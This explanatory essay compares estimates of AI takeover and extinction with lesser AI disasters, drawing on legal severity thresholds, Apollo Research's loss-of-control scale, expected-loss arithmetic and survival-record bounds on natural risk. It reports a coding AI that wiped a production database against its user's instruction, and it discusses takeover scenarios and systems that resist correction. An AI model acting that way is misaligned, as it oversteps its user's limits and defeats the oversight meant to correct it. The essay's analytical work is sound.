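# AI takeover that ends humanity and AI disasters that do not: how risk estimates compare them

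## What is being compared

The harms that artificial intelligence (AI) causes or could cause range widely in severity. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI to which over 100 experts contributed, lists medical misdiagnoses, mistakes in legal briefs and financial losses among the harms that already happen. It also discusses scenarios in which AI systems escape human control, and reports that some experts give credence to outcomes as severe as human extinction. Other disasters would fall between these extremes, killing thousands or millions of people but leaving the survivors able to rebuild. Anyone dividing money or attention among these dangers needs a way to compare them with one another and with older threats such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and pandemics.

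Two invented cases illustrate the comparison. In the first, a power company lets an AI system balance a regional grid. One night in January, the system misreads faulty sensor data and disconnects most of the power stations. Engineers switch the system off within hours but need nine days to restart the grid. Hospitals run out of fuel for their generators, people freeze at home, and several thousand die, but the region recovers after the power returns.

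In the other case, companies and governments have handed much of industry, research and defence to AI systems far more capable than people. The systems pursue goals nobody intended and defeat every attempt to shut them down, so humans never again decide anything important about their own future.

### Cause, extent and permanence

People discussing AI risk often confuse the cause of a harm with its extent and permanence. A malfunction caused the blackout, since the system failed to work as its operator intended. But a blackout with the same death toll could have had other causes. If the company had trained the system to cut costs, and it had learned to disconnect households whenever that saved money, the cause would have been misalignment, a tendency of an AI system to act against human intentions or values. If a saboteur had used an AI tool to break into the grid, the cause would have been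 misuse.

Researchers classify these causes differently. Bengio and colleagues count loss of control as a malfunction, alongside everyday faults such as invented citations. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates misuse from misalignment, adds a "systemic" category for harm that arises as AI spreads through society without any single culprit, and treats accidents as a factor that worsens all the other risks. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions" and argue that malfunctions might still occur even if misalignment were solved. A figure for "AI accidents" may therefore include or exclude takeover, depending on the classification used. In the broad sense, an AI accident is unintended harm from an AI system, whether the system broke down or pursued the wrong goal.

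Extent is how many people a disaster reaches and how badly it hurts them. Permanence is whether humanity can recover. A disaster can be extensive without being permanent. The Black Death, an example Grey and Segerie use, killed a third of Europe, but Europe recovered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the reverse, in which people permanently lose all meaningful influence over the course of civilisation but go on living and perhaps even prosper.

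Extinction is the death of all humans, although some studies also count a fall to a small number of survivors. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, such as a collapse from which no viable civilisation ever emerges. A non-extinction catastrophe is a disaster that causes very large harm but that humanity survives and can recover from. Authors differ on where "very large" begins. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at roughly a tenth of the world's population affected, which is a much lower bar than a tenth killed. A takeover that leaves everyone alive but permanently powerless is hard to classify by deaths, because it is an existential catastrophe but neither extinction nor a disaster from which humanity recovers.

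### Loss of control and takeover

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Some definitions also require that people be unable to regain control, which excludes cases where they could.

Developers can voluntarily use the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the part of the Code that applies to the most advanced models, the risk of loss of control comes from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That wording sets no minimum duration for the loss of control. The Code mentions harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse as a characteristic that can contribute to a systemic risk, but not as an essential one.

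The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) has a narrower definition, which requires that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control".

Stix and colleagues illustrate the difference with a real event. A coding AI system wiped a production database, the live data on which a service runs, after its user had told it to change nothing. The event fits the Code's definition because the user could not reliably direct the system, but it does not fit the Report's because regaining control was simple. (The Code lists loss of control among systemic risks, which must have a significant impact on the EU market, so one wiped database would probably not concern a regulator by itself.) The invented blackout also fits the Code's definition but not the Report's. It killed thousands of people, but the Report's definition depends on how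 hard it is to regain control, and the engineers switched the system off within hours.

In the main text of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues now write that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible", but their glossary and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keep the older phrase. "Extremely costly" covers events in which people eventually regain control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a study of how to respond to such events, bases its classification on the difference between "costly" and "impossible". Someone who asks experts for "the probability of loss of control" without choosing a definition could get answers about a deleted database, a ruinous but temporary emergency, or the end of human self-government.

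An AI takeover is a loss of control in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity as a whole. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a version in which AI systems that can outsmart people have goals at odds with human interests and may disempower the humans who try to control them. Humanity could also lose power gradually, with no decisive moment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how incremental AI development could produce, among other things, a culture made mostly by and for machines, with humans as its passive consumers.

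Neither route has to kill everyone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* includes the caveat that even an irrecoverable loss of control will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe. Whether a takeover with survivors would be an existential catastrophe is debatable. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) takes as a premise that the permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be one. He also explains that a reader could reject this premise on the grounds that disempowerment would be much less bad if the AI systems in charge would by default build a good future. The definition of existential catastrophe he quotes, from the philosopher Toby Ord, allows for this because Ord counts new kinds of moral agent as part of "humanity". Two people can therefore agree on the probability of takeover and still disagree about the probability of existential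 catastrophe.

A single event can in principle be both an accident and a takeover, because a disaster that begins by accident can end with AI systems in control. Most of the research attention has gone to takeovers that would start as accidents in the broad sense. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* noted that researchers had concentrated on cases where AI systems actively undermine control without anyone having designed them to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that "unintentional" describes the people involved, and that the system may be pursuing its goal effectively.

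Sienicki and Sienicki, though, describe a long chain of events by which an AI disaster becomes existential. An AI system does something hazardous, the effects reach the physical or social world, they spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and then efforts at preservation or recovery fail too. They argue that each link needs its own evidence or argument. A deadly blackout would support the early links, but it would show very little about the later ones if engineers intervened and the region recovered.

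### Why smaller harms look more probable

Most of the numbers in this debate are, or can be converted into, exceedance probabilities, which give the probability that harm reaches at least a given level within a given period. The figures below are invented and describe the worst AI disaster of the coming century in a world of 8 billion people.

| Deaths in the worst AI disaster | Exceedance probability | Probability of stopping before the next level |
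|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 | 20% | 15% |
| At least 1 million | 5% | 4% |
| At least 1 billion | 1% | 0.9% |
| Everyone | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The values in the middle column can only fall or stay the same from top to bottom, because the levels are nested. A disaster that kills everyone also kills at least 1,000 people, so every outcome counted in the bottom row is also counted in the top row. AI disasters with at least 1,000 deaths are therefore at least as probable as AI extinction, whatever the evidence. A forecaster who put AI extinction at 5% and an AI disaster with at least 1,000 deaths at 2% over the same period would have made a mistake.

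This logic applies only when both sides have the same cause and the same period, so it cannot rank AI extinction against an asteroid that kills 1,000 people. It also requires open-ended levels, such as "at least 1 billion deaths". If the level is instead "at least 1 billion deaths, but with survivors", either that disaster or extinction can be more probable. In the table, the disaster with survivors is nine times as probable as extinction, but it need not be. A takeover in which nobody dies is not counted in a table of deaths, so the logic does not show that it is less probable than a blackout that kills a thousand people.

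Judgments about evidence do not belong in such a table either. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 empirical studies of systems available up to mid-2025, looking for traits such as strategic deception that could enable loss of control. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. They stress that the label grades the strength and direction of the evidence, so it does not mean "improbable".

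### Expected loss and escalation

People dispute whether smaller disasters carry more expected loss than extinction, or deserve more effort. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. The most common way to combine them is expected loss, which multiplies the probability (p) of each possible outcome by its harm (h) and adds the results: p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …. The outcomes must not overlap, or the sum counts some deaths twice, so the calculation uses the right-hand column of the table and not the exceedance probabilities.

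It also needs a typical death toll for each band, taken here as 30,000 for the lowest, 30 million for the next, 3 billion for the one above, and 8 billion for extinction. The next table gives the expected deaths for the original figures and for a variant that raises the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 0.8% and leaves the other exceedance probabilities unchanged.

| Worst AI disaster | Expected deaths, extinction at 0.1% | Expected deaths, extinction at 0.8% |
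|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 million deaths | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| 1 million to 1 billion deaths | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Over 1 billion deaths, with survivors | 27 million | 6 million |
| Extinction | 8 million | 64 million |

Extinction accounts for about a fifth of the expected deaths if its probability is 0.1%, and about nine tenths if its probability is 0.8%. Both sets of figures are consistent with the nesting, and someone who knew only how often AI disasters kill a thousand, a million or a billion people could not distinguish between them.

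The difference is in the escalation probability, the probability that a disaster that has reached one level of harm goes on to reach a higher one. In the original figures, a disaster that has killed a billion people has a 10% chance of going on to kill everyone (0.1% divided by 1%), compared with 80% in the variant. The probability of extinction is the probability of the lowest level multiplied by each escalation probability in turn. For the original figures, this is 20% × 25% × 20% × 10% = 0.1%.

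There are reasons to expect the last factor to be small. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live scattered over the globe in very different circumstances, and that some could probably adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. There is also reason to expect the factor to be larger for a takeover than for an ordinary accident. Uuk and colleagues argue that a system which actively resists correction is "qualitatively harder to recover from" than one that merely behaves unpredictably. Unlike a volcanic eruption, a system that resists correction might work against the survivors. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is over how far this should raise the factor, whether from one in ten to eight in ten or from one in a million to one in a thousand.

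The harm figures are as open to dispute as the probabilities. The tables count only people alive today. If someone also counts the generations that extinction would prevent, and so treats it as ten times worse than 8 billion deaths, the first column shows 80 million instead of 8 million, and extinction ranks first without any change in the probabilities. Small disasters can also matter more than the tables suggest, because they can recur. The tables include only the century's worst event, but ten AI accidents a year with 5,000 deaths each would kill 5 million people over the century. How much effort a risk justifies depends on both the expected loss and how much of it a given measure would remove.

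These concepts lead to three comparisons. The first is between AI extinction and extinction from natural causes. Because the causes differ, only evidence about each hazard can show which is more likely. The second is between AI extinction and lesser AI disasters. An AI disaster that kills everyone also passes every lower death threshold, so extinction cannot have a higher exceedance probability than a lesser disaster, but this does not determine the chance of escalation or the expected loss. The third makes the same comparisons at other thresholds, such as a million deaths or a tenth of humanity, and a ranking at one threshold may not hold at another. Suppose a natural hazard has a 10% chance of killing a million people this century and AI has a 1% chance. If one in 10,000 such natural disasters would go on to kill everyone, and one in ten such AI disasters would, then AI is ten times less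 likely to kill a million people but a hundred times more likely to kill everyone.

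## Severity scales and where they draw their lines

The threshold for "catastrophic" AI risk varies widely. Under California law, serious injuries to 51 people can be enough. Grey and Segerie reserve the word for disasters that affect about a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people. Two forecasters who agree about what AI is likely to do can therefore give very different probabilities for an "AI catastrophe."

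### Thresholds in American law

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, requires large developers of the most heavily trained AI models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The law, available in full in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

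Harm on that scale does not qualify by itself. It must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

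The January blackout imagined earlier killed several thousand people but might not meet this definition. The system misread faulty sensor data, which is neither a cyberattack nor obviously any of the listed crimes, and it did not evade control, because the engineers switched it off within hours. A qualifying incident with more than 50 casualties may therefore be much less likely than an AI disaster of any kind with that many. Harm spread over many small incidents does not qualify either, however large the total.

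SB 53 also sets a much lower threshold for reporting. If a developer loses control of one of these models and even one person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result, the developer must report the incident to the state within 15 days.

California lawmakers lowered the main threshold while drafting their bill. An analysis for a State Assembly committee describes an earlier version that began at more than 100 people. New York made a similar change. Its RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, defined "critical harms" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In March 2026, the governor signed an amendment she had negotiated with the legislature, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI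 Models*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced "critical harms" with California's term, "catastrophic risk". The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), uses California's thresholds and takes effect on January 1, 2027. An incident with 70 serious injuries would have fallen below the threshold in both states' earlier versions but meets it in both final ones.

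SB 53 also requires each large developer to publish a framework with its own thresholds, which may have several tiers, for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Unlike the law's thresholds, these measure what a model can do rather than the harm that results. A company can test whether a model is able to help build a weapon, but it can't learn from that test how many people would die if somebody used the help, so even its highest tier doesn't correspond to a particular number of deaths.

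### National registers and wider definitions

The UK government's current risk register, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), was published in July and sorts risks to the country into five bands of impact, from "minor" to "catastrophic". Its companion, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), describes the top band in words, as the biggest impacts, "such as large numbers of casualties and fatalities, and high economic costs". Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* puts the middle band, "moderate", at up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. An AI incident that killed 60 people could therefore count as catastrophic in California but no more than moderate in the UK, unless its other effects pushed it into a higher band.

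American agencies have also set thresholds for national planning. Stix and colleagues describe how the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies defined a "national-level event" in the Strategic National Risk Assessment of 2011. The threshold was $100 million in direct economic losses for earthquakes, floods, hurricanes, wildfires and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, but $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. A hurricane that caused $500 million in losses would count while a data attack that caused the same losses would not, so the number of national-level events of each kind doesn't reliably show which kind does more damage.

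Stix and colleagues also quote a federal statute that defines global catastrophic risk without giving a number. It covers events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

A grid by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Grey and Segerie reproduce, has no figures either, but it separates a risk's scope from its severity, which a death toll combines. Scope can be personal, local, global, trans-generational (affecting numerous generations) or pan-generational (affecting all or almost all future generations). Severity can be imperceptible, endurable or crushing. "Crushing" means death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life.

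On this grid, the blackout is local, and crushing for the people it killed. Extinction is pan-generational and crushing. A takeover in which people survive but never regain power is also pan-generational, but whether it is crushing depends on how well people would live under the AI systems. That is much the same question as whether to accept Carlsmith's premise that permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, so the grid shows where the disagreement lies but doesn't settle it. The grid also doesn't provide numerical severity values that could be multiplied by probabilities.

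The table lists these scales roughly in order of where they begin. It includes the two main categories that Stix and colleagues propose for loss of control, discussed below.

| Scale | Term | Where it begins | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Strategic National Risk Assessment | National-level event | $100 million or $1 billion in direct losses, depending on the hazard | No upper limit |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from listed conduct | No upper limit |
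| Stix and colleagues | Bounded loss of control | $1.4 billion | Existential catastrophe |
| UK National Risk Register | Catastrophic | Two bands above "moderate", which covers up to 200 deaths | No upper limit |
| US statute on global catastrophic risk | Global catastrophic risk | Significant harm to civilisation worldwide | No upper limit |
| Grey and Segerie | Catastrophic | About 10% of humanity affected | Harm from which humanity cannot recover |
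| Stix and colleagues | Strict loss of control | Existential catastrophe | No upper limit |
| Bostrom's grid | Pan-generational and crushing | Death or drastic, permanent loss of quality of life across almost all future generations | No upper limit |

### Open top bands

Most of these scales have a top band with no upper limit. Under SB 53, an incident that kills 51 people and one that kills everybody both count as catastrophic, if the model's behavior is of a kind the law lists. This does little harm in such a law, because the developer's duties begin at the threshold and legislators don't need to distinguish among the disasters above it.

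Where the top band begins matters to anyone who uses the band's probability to judge how much there is to fear. If the band began at 1,000 deaths, its probability under the invented figures used earlier would be 20%, whether the probability of extinction was 0.1% or 0.8%.

The same problem affects comparisons between hazards. In the UK register, a pandemic, a national power outage and a failure of the water supply all have the top score for impact. Officials plot impact against likelihood, so the pandemic scenario ranks above the power outage only because it is more probable. The chart does not show which would be worse.

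The register is also unsuitable for comparing an AI accident with a takeover for other reasons. It assesses a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which is the worst plausible version once highly unlikely extremes are excluded. This would presumably exclude an outcome such as extinction. The register also classifies AI itself as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge like climate change, and assesses it by a separate method, though it does consider how AI might worsen sudden emergencies such as cyberattacks.

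Comparing likelihoods also takes care, because the government assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious attacks over two. An attack with a 3% chance over two years falls in the 1–5% band, but at a constant rate its chance over five years would be about 7%, which belongs in the next band up.

### Deaths or dollars

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, an incident qualifies if it harms enough people or destroys enough property. Dividing $1 billion by 50 people gives $20 million per casualty. Legislators chose the thresholds to define which incidents qualify, not to put a price on a life, but anyone who uses them to compare disasters treats 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage as equally bad.

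Stix and colleagues use a different conversion in some of their estimates: $50,000 per life, a value taken from the legal scholar Richard Posner. At that rate, $1 billion corresponds to 20,000 deaths. The two rates differ by a factor of 400, so the choice between them can determine whether a mainly deadly disaster ranks as more severe than a mainly expensive one.

Mixed criteria also make probabilities hard to reuse. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance of an AI incident with more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The chance of more than 50 deaths could be close to 4%, or it could be 0.1% if nearly all of the 4% comes from thefts and cyberattacks in which nobody dies. The combined figure is only an upper limit on the chance of the deadly incidents. It is even weaker evidence about much deadlier ones, since a series of ruinous cyberattacks would be little help in estimating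 how often AI disasters kill millions.

The UK register combines even more kinds of harm. It covers seven dimensions (human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment), and the overall score depends mainly on the most severe consequences among them. In the 2026 edition, the government raised the failure of water infrastructure to the top band because further analysis had shown much larger effects on essential services than it expected. The same band includes a pandemic scenario in which up to half the population has symptoms. It is sensible for an official planning emergency supplies to prepare for both, but their equal scores do not imply similar death tolls.

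A scale that counts only deaths would not have to weigh deaths against other harms, but it would leave out a takeover that kills no one. Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and databases of AI incidents each handle this problem differently, and their figures, like those above, are not interchangeable.

### Logarithmic scores and Apollo Research's taxonomy

In a November 2025 study for Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues tried to put the whole range of loss of control on one scale. To find out what researchers mean by the term, they searched 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies for scenarios, which they defined as passages that explain in detail how an outcome comes about, either as a story or as an argument. They kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control, including those in the EU's Code of Practice and the *International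 AI Safety Report*.

The last filter, concreteness, kept only scenarios whose outcomes the researchers could estimate the cost of, either from a published figure for a similar event or from their own rough calculation. Only 12 passed. Four end in human extinction, two are engineered pandemics and two are disruptions of critical infrastructure. The others are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic collapse and a case in which AI gradually makes people anxious and distrustful.

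The researchers wanted to measure the severity and persistence of each scenario. Severity is how many people it affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping both the AI system and any process it has started. They argue that economic loss can stand in for both properties, because disasters that hurt more people, or hurt them more, generally cost more, and harm that takes longer to interrupt has longer to accumulate. They cite evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions do more economic damage.

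The researchers had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the same estimate on both axes. Every scenario therefore has the same score for severity and persistence, and the graph contains only one measurement. It cannot show a disaster that is severe but short, or one that is mild but permanent. The researchers acknowledge that severity and persistence need not be equal in economic terms, but consider them nearly equal for these 12 scenarios.

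To turn a loss in dollars into a score, they use the formula

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The number in the denominator is $550 trillion, which they place at the top of the scale. A loss of $1 scores 0 and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. Between those losses, each tenfold increase adds about 6.8 points, whether from $1 million to $10 million or from $10 trillion to $100 trillion. The table applies the formula to some of their estimates.

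| Outcome of the scenario | Assumed loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system hacks financial systems and steals billions | $3 billion | 64.3 |
| AI email software makes more Americans anxious | $6.3 billion a year | 66.5 |
| AI systems black out parts of the EU and US for months | $2.3 trillion | 83.8 |
| AI helps terrorists cause a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89.3 |
| An AI-made virus kills 25–35% of humanity | $120 trillion | 95.5 |
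| Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | 100.0 |

Many of the loss estimates depend on bold assumptions. For the email scenario, the researchers assumed that anxiety disorders would rise by one percentage point among American adults, and counted the extra medical costs. For extinction, they averaged Posner's estimate of $600 trillion with the world's total wealth, $487 trillion. That average does not include any value for future generations.

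They then divided the scale into three categories. Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are easy to contain, such as the deleted database described earlier. This category ends at $1.4 billion, the higher of the 2011 thresholds for national-level events, adjusted for inflation. Bounded loss of control covers events that do great damage and are hard, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control covers maximally severe and permanent damage, notably extinction.

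The assumed loss from extinction is about 390,000 times the loss at the boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss of control. Their scores are 100 and 62, which could lead a reader to think extinction is less than twice as bad. A loss of about $23 million, less than the cost of many ordinary industrial accidents, reaches the midpoint of the scale. The death of 2 to 2.8 billion people scores only 4.5 points less than the death of everyone.

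The compression can make even a tenfold discrepancy look small. The researchers give the cost of the cheapest scenario as $30 billion in a note on their method, but as $3 billion in their list of estimates. The larger figure would score 71 and the smaller one 64 on a graph that runs to 100.

Using such scores to calculate expected loss would give badly wrong results. For a 10% chance of a $1.4 billion disaster and a 1% chance of extinction, multiplying probability by score gives 6.2 and 1, so the disaster looks about six times as important. Multiplying probability by dollars gives $140 million and $5.4 trillion, which makes extinction about 39,000 times as important. Stix and colleagues make no such calculation, since they offer no probabilities and use the scale only to sort scenarios.

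Eight of the 12 scenarios are Bounded, and the researchers conclude that the literature focuses mainly on this category. But 28 of the 40 scenarios dropped out because nobody could put a price on them, so the eight reflect which scenarios are easy to price more than what most worries researchers. The Bounded category also has such a high upper limit that the limit does not help much in sorting scenarios. The category contains both the anxious email users and a pandemic that kills over 2 billion people, although the assumed loss from the pandemic is about 19,000 times greater.

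The researchers found no scenario below $1.4 billion, and infer that "loss of control" should not refer to incidents like those already happening. This seems to me like weak evidence about the term, because they chose works that discuss the implications of future AI progress, and people who write scenarios about the future rarely describe small mishaps.

Takeover fits the scale worst. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because its outcome is so uncertain. Yet two of their four extinction scenarios come from works about permanent disempowerment, one by Carlsmith and one by the philosopher Leonard Dung. Both works describe extinction as a likely or prominent form of disempowerment, and Stix and colleagues priced these scenarios as extinction. A takeover that everyone survives has no obvious price, and if the economy kept growing under AI control, a measure based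 on economic loss might record no harm.

The researchers acknowledge many of these limits. They describe their boundaries as inexact and meant to provide intuitions. They call the line for existential catastrophe illustrative, since they found no numerical definition in the literature. They accept that economic impact may not be the best proxy and suggest that others try measures based on health or wellbeing. They note that extinction is unusually easy to price, which may have given it too large a share of the 12 scenarios. They also warn that an event can cascade from one category into the next, so a scenario's category reflects only how it ends, even if it could have escalated further.

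A logarithmic scale is still the practical way to show such different losses on one graph. On an ordinary scale with extinction at 100, the $16.7 trillion economic collapse would score 3 and the $3 billion theft would score 0.0006. All the scenarios except the deadliest pandemic and extinction would crowd together at the bottom. Equal distances on a logarithmic scale represent equal ratios, which also suits estimates as rough as these. For one scenario, in which an AI security system paralyses American infrastructure, the estimates run from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. That twentyfold range covers about 9 points, so the scenario's approximate place on the scale is clear despite the uncertainty about its cost. The scores keep the losses in the right order, and anyone who wants to weight the losses by probability can first convert the scores back into dollars.

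## Geological and disaster records: the comparison with natural hazards

A common argument for giving AI priority over asteroids and volcanoes is that people have survived natural hazards for about 200,000 years, so the chance that one of them kills everyone in any given century must be small, while no similar record limits the chance of a catastrophe from AI systems far more capable than people. Some prominent estimates of that chance are far higher than for natural hazards. *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse*, a study of solar flares, supervolcanoes, deadly pandemics and misaligned AI, also ranks AI as most likely the greatest danger of the four, though it warns that research on such events is necessarily speculative.

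The argument works better for extinction than for anything less.

### Two thousand centuries of survival

Suppose natural hazards had a 1% chance of killing everyone in each century. The chance of humans surviving 2,000 centuries would then be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. It is much easier to believe that the risk is lower than 1% than to believe that humans have been so lucky.

This calculation doesn't need a list of hazards, which is useful because scientists discovered many of them only recently. The philosopher Toby Ord gives asteroids as an example in *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, and only in 1980 did they propose that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. The calculation also covers any natural hazards that are still undiscovered, because humans have survived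 2,000 centuries of those too.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked out how low the risk must be. They assumed a constant extinction rate μ per year, so that

chance of surviving t years = e^(−μt)

They then asked how high μ could be before humanity's survival became implausible. If "implausible" means a 10% chance of surviving 200,000 years, the limit is ln(10) / 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. If it means one chance in a million, the limit is about 1 in 14,000 a year. A longer record of survival gives a lower limit, so the result also depends on when humanity began. The table converts their annual rates into risks per century.

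| Start of the record | Years survived | Risk per century that leaves a 10% chance of surviving so long | Risk per century that leaves a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 0.12% | 0.69% |
| Older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 0.07% | 0.44% |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 0.04% | 0.24% |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 0.01% | 0.07% |

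These are upper limits, and the record is just as compatible with a much smaller risk. The 10% is not the probability that the true risk exceeds the limit, because that probability would depend on what someone believed before looking at the record. The last row describes the survival of a whole genus, within which several species died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their limits against those species. Fossils suggest that a typical human-like species lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years, which is consistent with those limits. Modern humans probably drove some of these species to extinction.

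Survivorship could bias this calculation, since nobody could do it on a planet where humans had died out. If there were humans on thousands of planets, each with a high risk of extinction, the people on the few planets where humans survived would look back on an unbroken record and wrongly conclude that they were safe.

To test this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues supposed that early humans had to reach some further stage, such as language or science, before they could study their own past. If chance decides when that stage comes, the bias is small. In one of their examples, a species typically dies out within 1,000 years but would need a million years on average to reach the stage. The few species that do reach it nearly always do so early, so they look back on only about 1,000 years of history. People who look back on 200,000 years therefore still have good evidence that the risk is low.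 In the simplest version of the model, the limits rise by less than a factor of two, however long the stage takes to reach on average.

The limits fail only if the stage takes a fixed or nearly fixed time. If nobody could have developed science in less than 200,000 years, then everyone who asks the question has survived that long, and they can't infer anything about the risk from their survival. The researchers find this implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so human development did not follow a fixed timetable. The timing of early art may not show how soon people could have learned to date fossils, but other evidence depends less on humans having survived. Estimates from fossils put the chance that a typical mammal species dies out at no more than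 about 1 in 550,000 a year, well within the limits for the 200,000-year record.

More seriously, the limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen. Travel now spreads diseases that might once have killed only a local population, and a country could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

The record for AI is far too short to set a useful limit on the risk. ChatGPT came out nearly four years ago, and applying the same formula to four years instead of 200,000 rules out only an extinction risk above about 44% a year. The systems of those four years were also not the ones that takeover scenarios describe. But as Ord points out in the podcast, the lack of a useful limit is not evidence that the risk is high.

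Snyder-Beattie and colleagues nevertheless conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. Their main example is the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If a nuclear war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their loosest limit on natural risk. Both inputs are guesses, and the researchers say that estimates of human-made risk are far more speculative than those of natural risk. They mention artificial general intelligence only as a possible danger from future technology.

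### Ord's estimates

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance that each of various causes would lead to an existential catastrophe within 100 years. These are the main figures:

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1 billion |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1 million |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** |
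| Naturally arising pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| **All causes** | **1 in 6** |

Ord leaves pandemics out of the natural total because human activity affects how they start and spread. On these figures, the existential risk from unaligned AI is 1,000 times the combined risk from asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars.

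He told Wiblin and colleagues that the AI figure is the product of two guesses. He gives a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, in line with surveys of AI experts and the public. If that happens, he gives a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future, mainly because the researchers trying to align AI with human values find the task so difficult.

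Ord separates these numbers from the scientific ones in his book. He means them to show the order of magnitude and does not expect the evidence to compel readers to accept them. They account for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risks. If humanity kept mostly ignoring the dangers, he would put the total risk at about one in three.

Ord's 10% is an estimate of existential catastrophe from AI, which includes outcomes other than extinction. He told the interviewers that he was "not claiming that AI is an extinction risk". An AI system that went badly wrong might keep people alive, perhaps because they were the most interesting thing available to it. Ord would still call that an existential catastrophe, because humans would no longer control their future.

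In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed the four biggest risks without giving new numbers. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For AI, he saw both reassuring and worrying changes. He found the shift from game-playing agents to language models partly reassuring, because language models are not inherently agents and are trained on a great deal of writing about human values. Governments had also begun to take the danger seriously, but the largest technology companies were now racing one another. None of his estimates had moved far, given that he had rounded most of them to the nearest factor of ten. In a later interview with The Generalist, a newsletter and podcast, he still put the total risk at roughly one in six.

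### RAND's assessment for the US government

The federal statute that defines global catastrophic risk also ordered an assessment of such risks, which researchers at the RAND Corporation carried out. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the literature on AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The researchers could use geological records for impacts and eruptions, and astronomical observations for objects in space. The last column below converts their rates into chances per century.

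| Event | Average interval | Chance of at least one per century |
|---|---|---|
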